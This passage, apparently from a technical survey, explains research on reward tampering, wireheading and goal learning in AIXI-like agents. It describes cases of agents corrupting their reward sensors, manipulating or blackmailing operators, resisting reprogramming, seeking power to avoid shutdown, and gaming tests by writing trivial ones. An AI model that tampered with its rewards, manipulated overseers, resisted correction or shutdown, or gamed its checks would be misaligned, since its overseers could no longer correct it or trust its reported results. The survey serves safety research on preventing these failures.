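An agent might instead treat the number it receives as evidence about what the designers want. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how much this helps. In their model, each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot r$, which the designers intend, and the agent receives

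$$\hat r=C_s(\dot r)$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ may distort the reward differently in each state. One of their examples is a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and receives the maximum reward there.

They proved that without any assumption about the corruption, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose the robot receives 0.9 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The true rewards could be 0.9 and 0, with the shower corrupt, or 0.1 and 1, with the kitchen corrupt. The robot receives the same numbers in both worlds, and wherever it stands, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If it always chooses the kitchen, it loses nothing in the first world but 0.9 per step in the second. If it divides its time equally, it loses half as much, 0.45 per step, in both. In general, every policy's worst-case loss of true reward is at least half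 that of the worst policy.

Everitt and colleagues then assumed that some states are known to be safe and that at most $q$ of the $n$ others are corrupt. They also made the environment easy, with no traps, many states of high true reward, and the option of staying in any state. Even so, if $q$ is at least 2, an agent that maximizes received reward can lose up to $1-1/n$ per step, or 0.99 when $n$ is 100. Under a mild condition on its prior, an agent that maximizes its estimate of the true reward can lose just as much, because it cannot learn which states are corrupt.

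The agent can learn a state's true reward if it receives information about that reward while in another state. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is good. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can find all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most two states are corrupt, reports from five states are enough, because at least three of them are correct and agree. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so no other observation can contradict a corrupt reward.

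This cross-checking works for an agent that maximizes its estimate of the true reward. AIXI would learn just as well that the shower reward is false, but it would stay in the shower because it maximizes the reward it observes.

Where no cross-checking is possible, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilization, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent visits all states, chooses one at random from those with a received reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Raising $\delta$ increases the reward in the honest states but may leave fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. With the best threshold, the average loss per step in the easy environment is at most

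$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is now the number of all states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06.

They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave a received reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal tiles gave 0.9 and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared quantilization with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns from experience how much reward each action leads to. The standard version acted at random one time in ten, and the softmax version chose an action more often the higher its estimated reward. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

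| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. It received a reward of about 0.92 per step in all three settings, so anyone who looked only at the rewards it received would have thought it successful.

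The quantilizing agents' results only partly match what their definition implies. All three thresholds allow the same tiles, the goal tiles and the corrupt one. Choosing among them at random should give an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles are close to these values. With one goal tile, agents with the two higher thresholds did far worse, which the published definition does not explain. Individual runs also varied widely, because each agent settled on either a goal tile or the corrupt one.

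These methods do not yet protect against an agent that builds its own delusion box. In the model, the corruption in each state stays the same whatever the agent does. Everitt and colleagues list the case where the agent can influence the corruption as an open question.

### What rewards and discounts cannot change

Designers might hope to deter tampering with severe punishment. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the robot can try to take control of its reward for good. It succeeds with probability $p$ and then receives 1 at every step. If it fails, its owners pay it 0 forever. If it behaves well, it earns an average of $\bar r$. With $\Gamma_t$ for the discount weight that remains, it makes the attempt when

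$$p\,\Gamma_t>\bar r\,\Gamma_t,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\bar r$$

A robot that earns a reward of 0.84 a day tries to take control of its reward as soon as it is more than 84 per cent sure of success. The discount cancels when the robot compares trying with not trying, so its patience makes no difference unless taking control requires preparation during which it gives up reward.

A harsher punishment makes the robot more cautious. If its owners give it a reward of −99 at every step after a failed attempt, it waits until it is 99.84 per cent sure of succeeding. But death still counts as a reward of 0, so a robot that can destroy itself would do so to avoid that punishment, and the threshold falls back to 84 per cent. Punishment also deters only attempts that may fail, because the owners' −99 no longer reaches the robot after a successful one.

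Generous marks also raise the threshold. If the robot were certain of full marks every day whatever it did, it would gain nothing by tampering, but it would also have no reason to clean. A reward can guide the robot only if bad work earns less than good work, and as long as the robot has any doubt that its future work will earn full marks, it can gain by securing the maximum itself.

The choice of rewards and discount can therefore affect how confident the robot must be before it tampers, and how much preparation it is willing to do. But no such choice can make AIXI prefer a clean kitchen to a high reward, because its formula counts only the rewards it receives. Designers who want to remove the motive to tamper have to change what the agent maximizes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends a utility function that applies to the agent's model of the world.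 *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes design principles that remove an agent's reason to tamper.

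## Replacing the reward signal with a stated or learned goal

Several researchers have designed agents that learn and plan much as AIXI does but maximize something other than the reward they receive.

### A utility function on histories

Wyeth and Hutter think AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards people gave it, so they turn the goal into a part that designers can exchange. Their utility-based AIXI needs no reward. The environment sends only observations, and the agent applies a utility function $u$ to its history. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected utility:

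$$V_u^\pi=\sum_{h\ \text{finite}}P^\pi(h)\,u(h)+\int_{h\ \text{infinite}}u(h)\,dP^\pi(h)$$

For a finite history $h$, $P^\pi(h)$ is the probability that the interaction ends right after $h$. This is the semimeasure loss, interpreted as the agent's death. Ordinary AIXI treats every death as a reward of 0 from then on. Here the designers can instead give each way of ending its own utility, such as 0.9 for a robot that shuts down with the stove off and 0 for one that burns in a kitchen fire.

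A best policy exists if $u$ is continuous, including at histories that end. This requires that the later a history ends, the closer its utility is to that of continuing. A utility function that assigns 1 to running forever and 0 to ending on any day is not continuous, so a best policy is not guaranteed to exist.

Letting designers assign any utility to death can also make the agent's best value harder to compute. A program can approximate that value from below if it can approximate $u$ from below and if every ended history has the utility of its worst possible continuation. The rule about the stove violates the second condition, because a robot that had kept running might still have started a fire. The loss of computability is modest, since limit-computable approximations of AIXI need only a weaker property.

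A continuous utility can also be given to an agent as rewards, but the rewards then have to reach the agent through a channel. A utility-based agent calculates $u$ itself, so it gains nothing by sending a 1 through that channel.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a utility function of sense data, however elaborate, cannot refer to the outside world. A photograph of a clean kitchen taped over the robot's lens produces the same images as a real clean kitchen, and therefore the same utility. The goal-seeking agent used its delusion box for the same reason.

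But the history also includes the robot's actions, such as taping a photograph over the lens, so a utility function on the whole history can value the same images differently depending on how they came about. The designers cannot list every action that would make the evidence unreliable, but the agent may be able to identify these actions using its model of the world.

### Utility calculated from the agent's model

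Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, calculates utility in two steps. The agent first finds the single probabilistic program that best explains its history, which replaces AIXI's mixture of programs:

$$q_h=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It then applies the utility function to the internal states $z$ of this model and averages over what they might be:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_h)\,u(h,z)$$

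One of these states might be a clean kitchen. If the robot tapes a photograph of a clean kitchen over its lens, its model may still give only a 2 per cent chance that the real kitchen is clean, so the utility is 0.02. If it cleans and looks, the chance might be 95 per cent. The robot therefore has no reason to deceive itself, though it can still be wrong, for example if somebody else tapes the photograph over its lens at night.

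An agent that blocks or overwrites its own observations can also do worse at its task later. In one of Hibbard's examples, a binary variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one, and the agent earns 1 each time it predicts the next value correctly. If it observes the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it overwrites its observations. Hibbard gives two examples of this kind but no general proof. In both, the agent's task is to keep track of something, which already favours honest observation. He also concedes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe it.

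The designers have to write this utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they need a description that will match something in whatever model it learns. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", with text, pictures or recordings to identify John Smith. Until its model is good enough, the agent pursues a training goal of learning about its environment. If the description matches nothing in that model, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in an environment the designers know nothing about.

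A description that matches the wrong thing could do more harm. If the designers describe a clean kitchen with a thousand photographs, the closest match in the agent's model may be another photograph rather than a clean kitchen. Everitt and Hutter (2016) give the extreme case in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's reward input is part of the world, so a utility function on states of the world can assign 1 to every state in which the agent receives a reward of 1. An agent with this utility function tampers with its reward input just as AIXI does.

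### Reward as evidence about the goal

Designers who cannot write down the utility function can let the agent infer it. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, as LessWrong's *value learning* recounts, to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each one a probability given the history. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent rates each possible future by the probabilities that it would hold if that future came about:

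$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to its owner caring more about a clean kitchen than about quiet, and 0.2 to the reverse.

| Utility function | Robot cleans | Robot stands still |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$, cleanliness (0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| $u_2$, quiet (0.2) | 0.4 | 1 |

Cleaning has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and standing still has 0.2. If the robot cleans and receives a reward of 0.8, it can be certain of $u_1$, because $u_2$ would have produced 0.4.

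Everitt and Hutter studied an agent that learns from rewards in this way. After it receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions that assign $r$ to $s$ and rescales their probabilities:

$$C(u\mid s,r)=\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{\sum_{u'}C(u')\,[u'(s)=r]}$$

The square bracket is 1 if the equation in it holds and 0 otherwise. This rule alone does not prevent tampering. If the robot stands still and fixes its reward at 1, only $u_2$ fits, so the robot becomes certain that its owner wants quiet. Under that belief, standing still is worth 1, which is more than 0.72. In general, every utility function that is still possible after the update assigns exactly $r$ to the state, so the expected utility is always $r$ and the agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximizer.

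Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by restricting which actions the agent may take. The agent has two predictions about rewards. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that reward $r$ will arrive in state $s$, tampering included, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility function assigns $r$ to $s$. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for all }r$$

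If the robot stands still with its reward fixed at 1, the first probability of a reward of 1 is 1 and the second is 0.2, so the action is forbidden. Cleaning and standing still with an honest channel both pass. For allowed actions the value reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The formula no longer includes the received reward, and the robot cleans without the designers having to tell it which actions count as tampering.

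In a small simulation, the agent could choose among 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the reward channel. The channel could pass the reward on unchanged, reverse its sign, or be stuck at −3 or at 3. A reward maximizer always chose a state with the channel stuck at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the channel left the reward unchanged.

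The restriction does not catch every fault. If two utility functions assign 0 to the same state, a channel stuck at 0 passes the test in that state, because a working channel would also deliver 0. Everitt and Hutter say that this fault and a reversed sign are allowed throughout one of their examples, but by their own definition both pass only in the state where the utility functions agree. The agent has no incentive to cause such a fault, though it might do so by accident.

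The incentive may return if the pool includes a utility function whose value is whatever reward number arrives. No reward, honest or not, can count against this function. Cohen and colleagues described the same difficulty for AIXI's two hypotheses. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will have too little weight to matter.

The designers still have to supply the prior $C(u)$, and it must agree with $B$ wherever the channel is honest. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating the prior from a few states that the designers can guarantee to be honest. Their simulation had ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, so it needed at least two such states, and two well-chosen ones were enough. Their theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. They left the case of several actions and rewards open.

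The evidence can also be the reward function that the designers wrote down. This is the idea of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. As *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) explains, the method treats the stated reward $\tilde r$ as an observation about the true one, $r^*$, made in the environments $M$ that the designers had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

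$$P(r^*\mid\tilde r,M)\propto P(\tilde r\mid r^*,M)\,P(r^*)$$

Suppose the designers tested the robot in a tiled kitchen and stated a reward of 1 for every mopped floor. The robot's new home has a silk rug. The robot assigns probability 0.9 to a true reward of 1 for mopping the rug and 0.1 to a true reward of −20. The stated reward doesn't change these probabilities, because the test kitchen had no rug and the designers would have written the same reward in either case. Mopping the rug has an expected reward of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the robot leaves it alone, whereas a robot that took the stated reward literally would mop it.

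*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets the designers write a separate reward for each test environment and combines these rewards as observations. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the agent ask the designers to choose between reward functions, and report substantially better results in new environments than with the original method.

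If the agent asks the designers questions, it can influence their answers, but it cannot change a reward function that they wrote before switching the agent on.

### Agents that steer what they learn

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it learns. Its current values may affect how willingly it learns new ones and whether it manipulates the learning process.

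Suppose the robot can ask its owner what she wants before it acts, or can talk her into answering "quiet". The table shows what each plan is worth under three ways of valuing the future.

| The robot values the future by | Clean without asking | Ask, then obey | Talk her into "quiet", then stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief it has today | 0.72 | 0.616 | 0.2 |
| The belief it will have afterwards | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1 |
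| What its owner wanted all along | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.2 |

A robot that uses today's belief prefers not to ask, because there is a 20 per cent chance that the answer would lead it to stand still, which it now values at only 0.2. A robot that uses its later belief, as Dewey's agent does, would choose to ask, but would prefer to manipulate the answer. Only the third robot asks and then follows an honest reply.

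Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call the third kind of learning uninfluenceable. The goal depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the history is merely evidence about which environment the agent is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

A process for learning a reward function $R$ is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can shift the $R$ that the agent expects to learn.

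An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so what it is rewarded for does not change on average. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

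A riggable agent may even choose an action that is worse by every standard it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1.

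They also simulated this on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The standard learner adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and stayed undecided between the careers if it asked neither. The counterfactual learner adopted the answer the mother would give if asked, which the researchers defined as the correct one.

| Parents' answers | What the standard learner did | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual learner |
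|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, though it knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying because the agent could predict what it would learn and avoided asking so that it would not have to act on the answer. The researchers chose the mother's answer as the standard, so the true scores show how much steering lowers the score by that standard. They are not evidence that the counterfactual learner finds out what the child really ought to do.

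The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is told to maximize the reward function that somebody will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write that reward function itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward function that people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the contents.

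For this to work, the designers must define in advance what counts as asking, answering and not switching the agent on. They also give up some control, because a process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, in the researchers' judgement.

### Goals that need no teacher

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents learn about their environment for its own sake, so nobody has to send a reward or state what the owners want. Hibbard gives the utility function of one version as

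$$u(h)=-\rho(h)$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the agent assigned to the history beforehand. Only the history at one fixed future step counts. The agent prefers histories it considered improbable, so it chooses actions whose results it cannot foresee.

Suppose the robot may open one drawer. It believes there is a 90 per cent chance that the first contains forks and a 10 per cent chance that it contains spoons, so opening it has an expected utility of −(0.9² + 0.1²) = −0.82. It believes the second is equally likely to contain any of four things, so opening that one has an expected utility of −4 × 0.25² = −0.25. This is higher, so the robot opens the second drawer.

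The formula does not depend on whether the knowledge is useful. Rolling a die has an expected utility of −6 × (1/6)² = −0.17, which is better than opening either drawer. An agent that takes every environment to be a deterministic program rules out five sixths of the remaining weight with each roll, so it counts the result as knowledge. Hibbard wanted an approach that works for many kinds of goals and considered this one too specialized.

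A desire for knowledge could still serve as a training goal, which the agent pursues before switching to its real goal. The designers would then need to be sure that the agent does not rewrite itself to keep the training goal.

### Keeping a goal through self-modification

An agent that can reach its own program can change its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that what it does with this ability depends on a detail in the definition of value. With geometric discounting, all three definitions they compared have the form

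$$Q=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u'(h_{1:k})\Big]$$

They differ in the utility function $u'$ that judges the future and in the policy $\pi'$ from which the agent predicts its later actions.

Suppose a robot with discount factor $\gamma=0.99$ gets a utility of 0.84 a day by cleaning. It could replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then stand at the charger, which gives a utility of 0.2 a day under its present function. The discount weights over all future days add up to 100.

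| Value definition | Judges the future by | Predicts its actions from | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy | 84 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 84 | 84 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | 84 | 20 |

Only the realistic robot has a reason to keep its goal. The hedonistic robot rewrites its goal. The ignorant robot is indifferent, because it does not foresee that a new goal would change what it does, so it may damage itself by accident. AIXI is ignorant in the same way about its own program, since the row of maxima in its formula assumes that AIXI will choose every later action.

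Hibbard had already proved that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement will never modify itself. Everitt and colleagues strengthened this result for realistic agents. No matter how such an agent breaks ties, every policy it adopts still acts optimally by its original goal. Their proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic agent whose goal is to receive high rewards keeps that goal and still interferes with the cable.

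The robot's tendency to protect its goal is a problem if the goal is wrong. If the owners want to reprogram it to value quiet, it has a reason to resist, because under its current goal it expects a utility of 20 if reprogrammed and 84 if not. A value learner that judges everything by its current beliefs has a reason to remove its own ability to learn, just as the robot in the earlier table preferred not to ask. It may also remove any rule that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

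### A prior over goals

Every design that aims at what the owners want requires the designers to get something else right in place of the reward signal: a utility function, a description to match against a model, the definition of an answer, or a prior over goals. A prior may look like the easiest to supply, since AIXI already has one over environments. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a similar prior over all computable utility functions might work.

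But experience corrects the prior over environments more than the prior over utility functions. A wrong program for the environment eventually predicts a wrong observation, at least for the actions the agent takes. A wrong utility function loses weight only if somebody provides evidence on the point where it is wrong. Human goals contain many exceptions, and a simplicity prior penalizes each one. Suppose one candidate goal is to clean the kitchen, and another adds that the robot must never use the cat's blanket as a rag. If the exception takes 20 more bits to write, the prior gives the goal without it about a million times as much weight. Rewards for days when the blanket was out of reach don't change that ratio.

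More evidence would help, and *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes we can get it by placing a person in any simulated situation, with false memories if necessary, and watching what they do. Even this generous assumption leaves practical problems unaddressed. For example, the agent might act on its estimate of the utility function too early, or the estimate might fail in new circumstances, and AIXI's unlimited computing power would solve neither problem.

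*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour, and argues that the widespread use of simple utility functions has hidden this possibility. Someone who loves their cat probably does not want its blanket used as a rag, and a robot could work this out without any reward that involved the blanket. The robot would need a model of how human values fit together, and its designers would have to supply that model or a reliable way to learn it.

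## Limiting how far ahead the agent cares

Designers who keep the reward signal can still limit how far ahead the agent looks. The agent still has a motive to tamper, but tampering usually takes preparation, and an agent that gives little weight to the distant future may not find that preparation worthwhile.

### How much preparation a horizon allows

Suppose honest work pays 0.8 a step. If the robot tampers, it receives nothing for $c$ steps while it prepares. After that it receives 1 a step with probability 0.95, and nothing otherwise. Under geometric discounting, delaying a constant income by $c$ steps multiplies its value by $\gamma^c$, so the robot tampers if

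$$0.95\,\gamma^{c}>0.8$$

In an undiscounted episode of 50 steps, the condition is $0.95\,(50-c)>0.8\cdot 50$. The table gives the longest preparation for which tampering yields more reward. In the last column, the robot prepares alongside its usual work and still receives a reward of 0.7 per step.

| Time preference | Earning nothing while preparing | Earning 0.7 while preparing |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.9$ | 1 step | 8 steps |
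| Geometric, $\gamma=0.99$ | 17 steps | 91 steps |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.999$ | 171 steps | 915 steps |
| Quadratic, at age 100 | 18 steps | 149 steps |
| Undiscounted episode of 50 steps | 7 steps | 29 steps |

If the robot receives no reward while it prepares, its limit under geometric discounting is about a quarter of the effective horizon. Under quadratic discounting, the limit grows with the robot's age and reaches 1,874 steps at age 10,000, so a robot that leaves its cable alone in its first year may interfere with it in its thirtieth.

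A short horizon reduces the opportunity for tampering but does not eliminate it. If tampering needs no preparation, the discount cancels out, as before, and the robot tampers. Preparation that loses the robot little reward is nearly as bad, as the last column shows. If the robot could prepare without losing any reward, no discount rate would deter it.

The same inequality applies to legitimate projects. Suppose rebuilding the kitchen brings no reward for $c$ steps and then permanently raises the reward from 0.8 to 0.95. At $\gamma=0.99$, the robot rejects an 18-step rebuild for the same reason it rejects an 18-step plan to tamper. Designers who shorten the horizon to prevent the tampering therefore also prevent the rebuild.

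### Patience and keeping options open

A patient robot may also have more reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied this in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. They defined the power of a state $s$ as the value an optimal agent can get from there, averaged over a range of reward functions $R$:

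$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The definition subtracts the reward for $s$ because the agent is already in that state, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, which is the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

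Their first theorem holds at every discount rate. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second, counting all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Few environments have the exact symmetry this requires. The second theorem needs less symmetry but covers only agents that maximize long-run average reward, the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because being off is only one of many states they could end up in.

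A small example shows how much the discount matters. A robot can switch itself off for good, or enter a hall and then settle in one of three rooms. The rewards for being off, for the hall and for each room are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that switching off is optimal is

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac{\gamma}{4}$$

This is 50 per cent for a robot that values only the next reward ($\gamma=0$), 27.5 per cent at $\gamma=0.9$, and just over 25 per cent at $\gamma=0.99$. With 99 rooms, the chance is still 50 per cent at $\gamma=0$ but only about 6 per cent at $\gamma=0.9$. A moderate discount therefore gives little protection when the options are a step or two away, and more when the robot needs a long time to reach them.

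The main weakness of the theory is that designers do not assign rewards to states at random. A designer who wants the robot to switch off at night can give the off state a high reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but add that it may be hard to find a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems also concern optimal policies in fully observable environments, and a kitchen is not fully observable. They do not show when an agent that keeps its own options open takes options away from people. The claim that agents with $\gamma$ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

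A short horizon may also change the kind of power an agent seeks without stopping it from seeking power. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), greedier policies might accumulate short-term power, and farsighted ones long-term power.

### A sealed room and rewards that end with the episode

Michael Cohen argued that advanced agents would tamper, but he made an exception for an agent sealed in a room with its operator. He had earlier helped design such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which is based on AIXI and was introduced in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019).

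BoMAI's life consists of episodes of $m$ steps. In each step it prints a text on a screen, and an operator in the same room types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. During episode $i$ the agent maximizes only

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\Big]$$

where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of that episode. It gives no weight to later episodes, and it calculates the expectation from the single most probable model of the world instead of AIXI's mixture.

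No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the computer first ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time he leaves, all the episode's rewards are fixed. Suppose an episode has 50 steps and honest answers earn a reward of 0.8 per step. After step 20, the agent could persuade the operator to go out and build a machine that sends it a reward of 1 at every step forever. The agent would lose 30 × 0.8 = 24 in reward from the current episode, and the machine's rewards would all come in later episodes, which the agent gives no weight.

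BoMAI's preferences are time-inconsistent by design, since it gives the next episode's rewards no weight until that episode begins, then full weight. Unlike the robot with the shelf, it has no motive to restrict its choices in later episodes, because those choices don't affect the current episode's rewards, which are all it maximizes now.

To help the agent learn all this, a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and does so more often when the agent expects to learn more from it. The share of episodes the mentor controls falls to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, assuming that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the candidates it considers. They expect, but have not proved, that it will do far better than people.

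### The memory cell, and what the theorem covers

Storing the rewards on the computer leaves a loophole. Under one version of the signal hypothesis, the reward is whatever number a certain memory cell holds. An agent that came to believe this might trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes the cell.

Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior. They weight each candidate model of the world in proportion to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and $\ell$ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode. Memory use between episodes is unlimited. A model in which outside events change the current episode's rewards must represent the outside world during the episode, which should take more cells than representing only the room. With $\beta=1/2$, 20 extra cells divide a model's weight by about a million.

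They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. An agent that plans with a benign model has nothing to gain outside. Their theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big[\text{from some episode on, the agent uses only benign models}\big]=1$$

The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. To support the memory assumption, the researchers found that the memory use of the better agents on a public leaderboard rose with the size of the environment. This does not come close to showing that an accurate model of a room needs less memory than one that also tracks what happens to the memory cell outside the room.

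The theorem also doesn't give an episode by which the agent becomes safe, and for any particular $\beta$ some chance of failure may remain. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. The mentor can open the door a few times early on, so the agent soon learns that an open door means no more reward. They expect this to happen long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which restates the result two years later, still makes only informal claims about this period.

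The room does not stop the agent from manipulating the operator inside it. In a 50-step episode, spending seven steps winning his trust can still increase its reward. BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, and he can only judge their correctness as far as he is able. Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe failure that people can fix by trial and error. If a solution turns out to be faulty, a team can ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its new proposal. But the team has to discover the fault before acting on the answer. A wrong cancer treatment that convinced the operator could harm patients, even though the agent gained nothing from the harm.

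They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could demand high rewards by threatening to cause damage outside. Since it can act outside only through the operator, he can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This is a good answer if the operator keeps calm, but it means giving up whatever useful work the agent did in that episode.

Even if all the assumptions hold, BoMAI cannot be computed in practice, and the room suits only agents that answer questions, not a robot that has to wash plates and answer the door.

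### One step of reward, with a person's foresight added

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, described a method for agents that must act in the open. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, shorten the horizon to a single step and let an overseer supply the foresight. In state $s_i$ the agent chooses

$$a_i=\arg\max_a\big[\,r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\,\big]$$

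where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must give this approval without seeing how the action turns out.

Suppose cleaning earns 0.8 today, while sorting the cupboards earns nothing today but makes every later day easier. A robot with a one-step horizon never sorts the cupboards on its own. If its owner gives sorting an approval of 0.9 and cleaning none, the robot sorts them. Fetching a screwdriver to open the reward box also earns nothing today, and the owner sees no use for it, so the robot goes on cleaning.

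The overseer's approval, unlike the bonus in potential-based shaping, changes which action is best, because a one-step agent ignores any later deductions. If the approval equals the value an optimal agent could achieve next, the agent acts optimally. If the approval equals the value a given expert could achieve next, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and often better.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers do not want. Single-step hacking needs only one bad action, while multi-step hacking needs at least two, neither of which is enough alone. They prove that at each step a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all later ones too. The robot may still try to make a single step look better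 than it is, for example by claiming that it needs the screwdriver for a loose hinge. But it gains nothing from a screwdriver it can use only tomorrow, unless the claim itself earns approval today.

### What happened in the experiments

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a small programming task and then a program to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the task. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, every test used a list already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed them all. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned a lower measured reward but did better on tests the researchers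 had kept back.

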